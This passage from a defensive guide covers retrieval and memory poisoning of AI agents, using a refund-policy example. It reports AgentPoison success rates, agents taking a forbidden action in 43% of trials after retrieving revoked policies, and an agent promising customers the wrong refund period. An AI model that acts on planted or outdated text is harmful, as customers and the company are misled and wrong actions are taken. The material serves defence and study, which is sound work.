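Let *n₁* be the number of votes for the leading answer when all the passages are clean, and *n₂* the number for the runner-up. At worst, each of *m* planted passages replaces one that supported the leader and votes for the runner-up instead. The leader still wins if

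n₁ − m > n₂ + m, so m < (n₁ − n₂)/2

Suppose a refund question retrieves ten clean passages. Seven lead to "30 days", one leads to "180 days" because the model misreads a warranty, and two give no answer. Then *m* must be below 3, because two planted passages could reduce the vote to 5 to 3, and three could tie it at 4 to 4. With fewer than three, "30 days" still wins whatever the planted passages contain, provided the model answers consistently.

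This is called a certified bound. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is correct and provably stays correct within the limit. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice news questions but 31–38% when the model had to write its own answer.

The company must assume a value for *m*, because it sees only the votes after any attack. The bound also fails if poison fills most of the slots. In the kettle example, the notice and the note both support 180 days. If the official page and the old ticket support 30 days and the manual doesn't address the question, the vote is tied. The agent can then pass the question to an employee, which is safer than picking a side. The method requires extra model calls and works poorly on questions that need several passages.

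### Confirming actions that rest on doubtful text

Wrong answers do the most damage when the agent acts on them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' decisions, sets out what the software should do when a detail of a planned action, such as a bank account number, comes from untrusted web content. It should block the action, identify the source, remove the detail, ask for confirmation and keep the text out of memory. The survey presents this as a design requirement, not a tested defence. To meet the requirement, the software needs a record of which passage supplied which detail.

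For refunds, the company can require confirmation whenever the decision depends on a low-trust passage or on one less than a month old. The age condition matters because the contractor's notice came from a trusted staff account.

A person may need to confirm only a small share of refunds. Suppose the agent issues 300 refunds a day, of which 30 come more than 30 days after purchase. The other 270 are valid under either rule, so only the 30 depend on the notice and need confirmation. The person confirming them should check the refund software or ask the policy owner, because the agent's explanation will repeat what is in the notice. Confirmation prevents improper refunds but doesn't stop the agent from telling customers the wrong refund period.

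### Defences for agent memory

An agent's notes need their own checks, because the agent writes them without review. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which screens text before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In the strictest version, a language model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model looks for signs that hidden instructions have misled the first.

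Without a defence, the planted text changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. With the strictest version of the defence and the retrieval screen, the average fell below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. The defence did little harm to honest use in a simulated working week. For the A-MEM memory system, answer quality fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale with most models. It fell further with Llama under some settings, because Llama rejected useful memories along with harmful ones. None of the attackers knew about the defence.

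*MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on how each retrieved memory shifts a model's internal state away from the user's original request, which avoids repeated calls to a large model. On a question-answering task, the success rate of AgentPoison attacks at the retrieval stage fell from 46.7% to 19.6%, averaged over four models. The average time per task hardly changed, at about 23 seconds.

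The end-to-end results are less impressive. Averaged over the same four models, the method cut the attack measure from 55.9% to 31.3%, while a plain perplexity filter cut it to 31.8%. The method also needs access to a model's internal state, so for hosted models Liu and colleagues used a small Llama model as a stand-in.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

Suppose the company deletes the notice from the shared drive to remove the 180-day rule for good. The removal tests show that this would achieve little, because the agent's own note repeats the rule and was enough to keep the agent giving the wrong answer.

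*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how such copies accumulate. In its example, a user named Alice tells an agent her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting Alice's message leaves the summary, the fact and the profile entry in place, along with remnants in the database, the search index and last night's backup.

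In their largest experiment, Ameur and colleagues found that someone with access to all the stored files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Even when the system encrypted each item separately and destroyed the original message's key, 67 were still readable, because the agent had copied them into other memories. The study concerns privacy, but a false refund rule would survive in the same places. The researchers also found that when Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

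Many memory systems don't delete records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that systems usually forget a record by lowering its weight over time, so the right query can still retrieve it. Other systems keep an outdated record and mark it as revoked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether that mark has any effect, using an organisation's old policies alongside their replacements.

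Two of the five systems still returned the revoked policy in every search and ranked it above the current one, though Mem0, one of the two, did so only with its default filter switched off. Agents then took the forbidden action in 43% of trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, since nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. Excluding revoked records from the search reduced it to zero. After quarantining the notice, the company should therefore run a refund question and confirm that the notice's identifier no longer appears in the results.

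### Finding everything derived from the poison

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes a message and everything the model derived from it. Identifying what the model derived is the hard part. Ameur and colleagues use a cautious rule that treats every text in the prompt when the agent wrote a memory as a source of that memory. This rule catches everything the agent wrote under the poison's influence, but it also flags for deletion memories that the poison didn't influence, if it was in the prompt when the agent wrote them.

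If a memory has *f* source messages and the company removes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

(1 − p)^f

With *p* = 1%, 27% of such memories survive when *f* = 130 and 96% survive when *f* = 4. The measured results were similar. Removing 1% of messages erased 73% of derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. If the agent writes memories from short stretches of conversation, a later clean-up therefore destroys far fewer of them, and in these tests the agent also gave better answers. The agent can rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call per affected session.

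*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to repair an agent after someone has identified the faulty memories, for example with Tan and colleagues' method. The comparison used 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Poisoning caused 42 of the faults, and the rest were outdated, misattributed or garbled records.

| Repair | Correct answer afterwards | Harmless memories kept | Repaired cases that failed again | Model calls |
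|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34% | 79% | 43% | 4.1 |
| Empty the whole memory | 41% | 0% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to redo | 77% | 100% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies and redo the affected steps | 85% | 100% | 27% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies but redo every step | 84% | 100% | 7% | 24.0 |

The tracing method follows logged links from each faulty memory to the claims, plans and notes that used it. It keeps those that have independent support and redoes the steps that affect the answer. Emptying the memory worked poorly because it also deleted information the agent needed to answer correctly. Redoing everything was the most durable repair, though it took four times as many model calls as redoing selected steps. The extra calls seem justified for one important false rule.

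These cases are a limited test of removing copies. The method found 143 derived memories that might be affected and quarantined none of them, because nearly all had other support. It keeps a memory if even one source supports any part of it, which is lenient for a poisoning investigation. The method also can't follow links that the runtime didn't record.

Where the links are missing, the company can remove everything from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined three measures, each from 0 to 1:

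score = harmonic mean(poison removed, useful content kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. Removing by source would have missed the contractor's notice, because the notice came from a trusted account. Everything that account changed in the same period would still need checking.

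### Rebuilding and checking the result

The company first closes the path the poison came through. Otherwise, the next import may put back what staff have just removed.

| What to remove | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The file, including synced and re-uploaded copies | Provenance, and a search for the same wording |
| Its passages and their embeddings in every index | The file's identifier; check old indexes kept for fallback |
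| Cached answers | The passage identifiers saved with each answer; if there are none, empty the cache |
| Notes, summaries and profile entries | Logs of sessions that retrieved the notice, then of sessions that retrieved those notes |
| Copies in backups | Not usually worth editing, but staff must repeat the removal after any restore |

It then rebuilds the index from the last trusted snapshot of the corpus and adds back the legitimate changes made since. This is slower than deleting rows, but it also removes undetected copies of the poison, as long as those copies entered after the snapshot and staff review the changes before adding them back.

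Next, the company reruns its 1,000 reference questions and the 200 refund questions from the week before the alarm. The target for the refund questions is about five answers of "180 days", because the model made that many ordinary mistakes before the notice arrived. Staff should also look beyond the top five results, because a reworded copy in eighth place does no harm today but could move up when someone removes a page above it.

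The last step is to correct the wrong answers customers have already received. Suppose the retrieval log shows the notice or the note in 160 conversations. The agent promised 180 days in 110 of them and issued nine refunds more than 30 days after purchase. More customers may have received the wrong answer from the cache, which the agent used without a new search. As Wang and colleagues point out, repairing the agent's memory cannot undo actions outside it. Staff have to write to the affected customers with the correct refund period, and someone with authority over refunds has to decide whether to honour the agent's promises.
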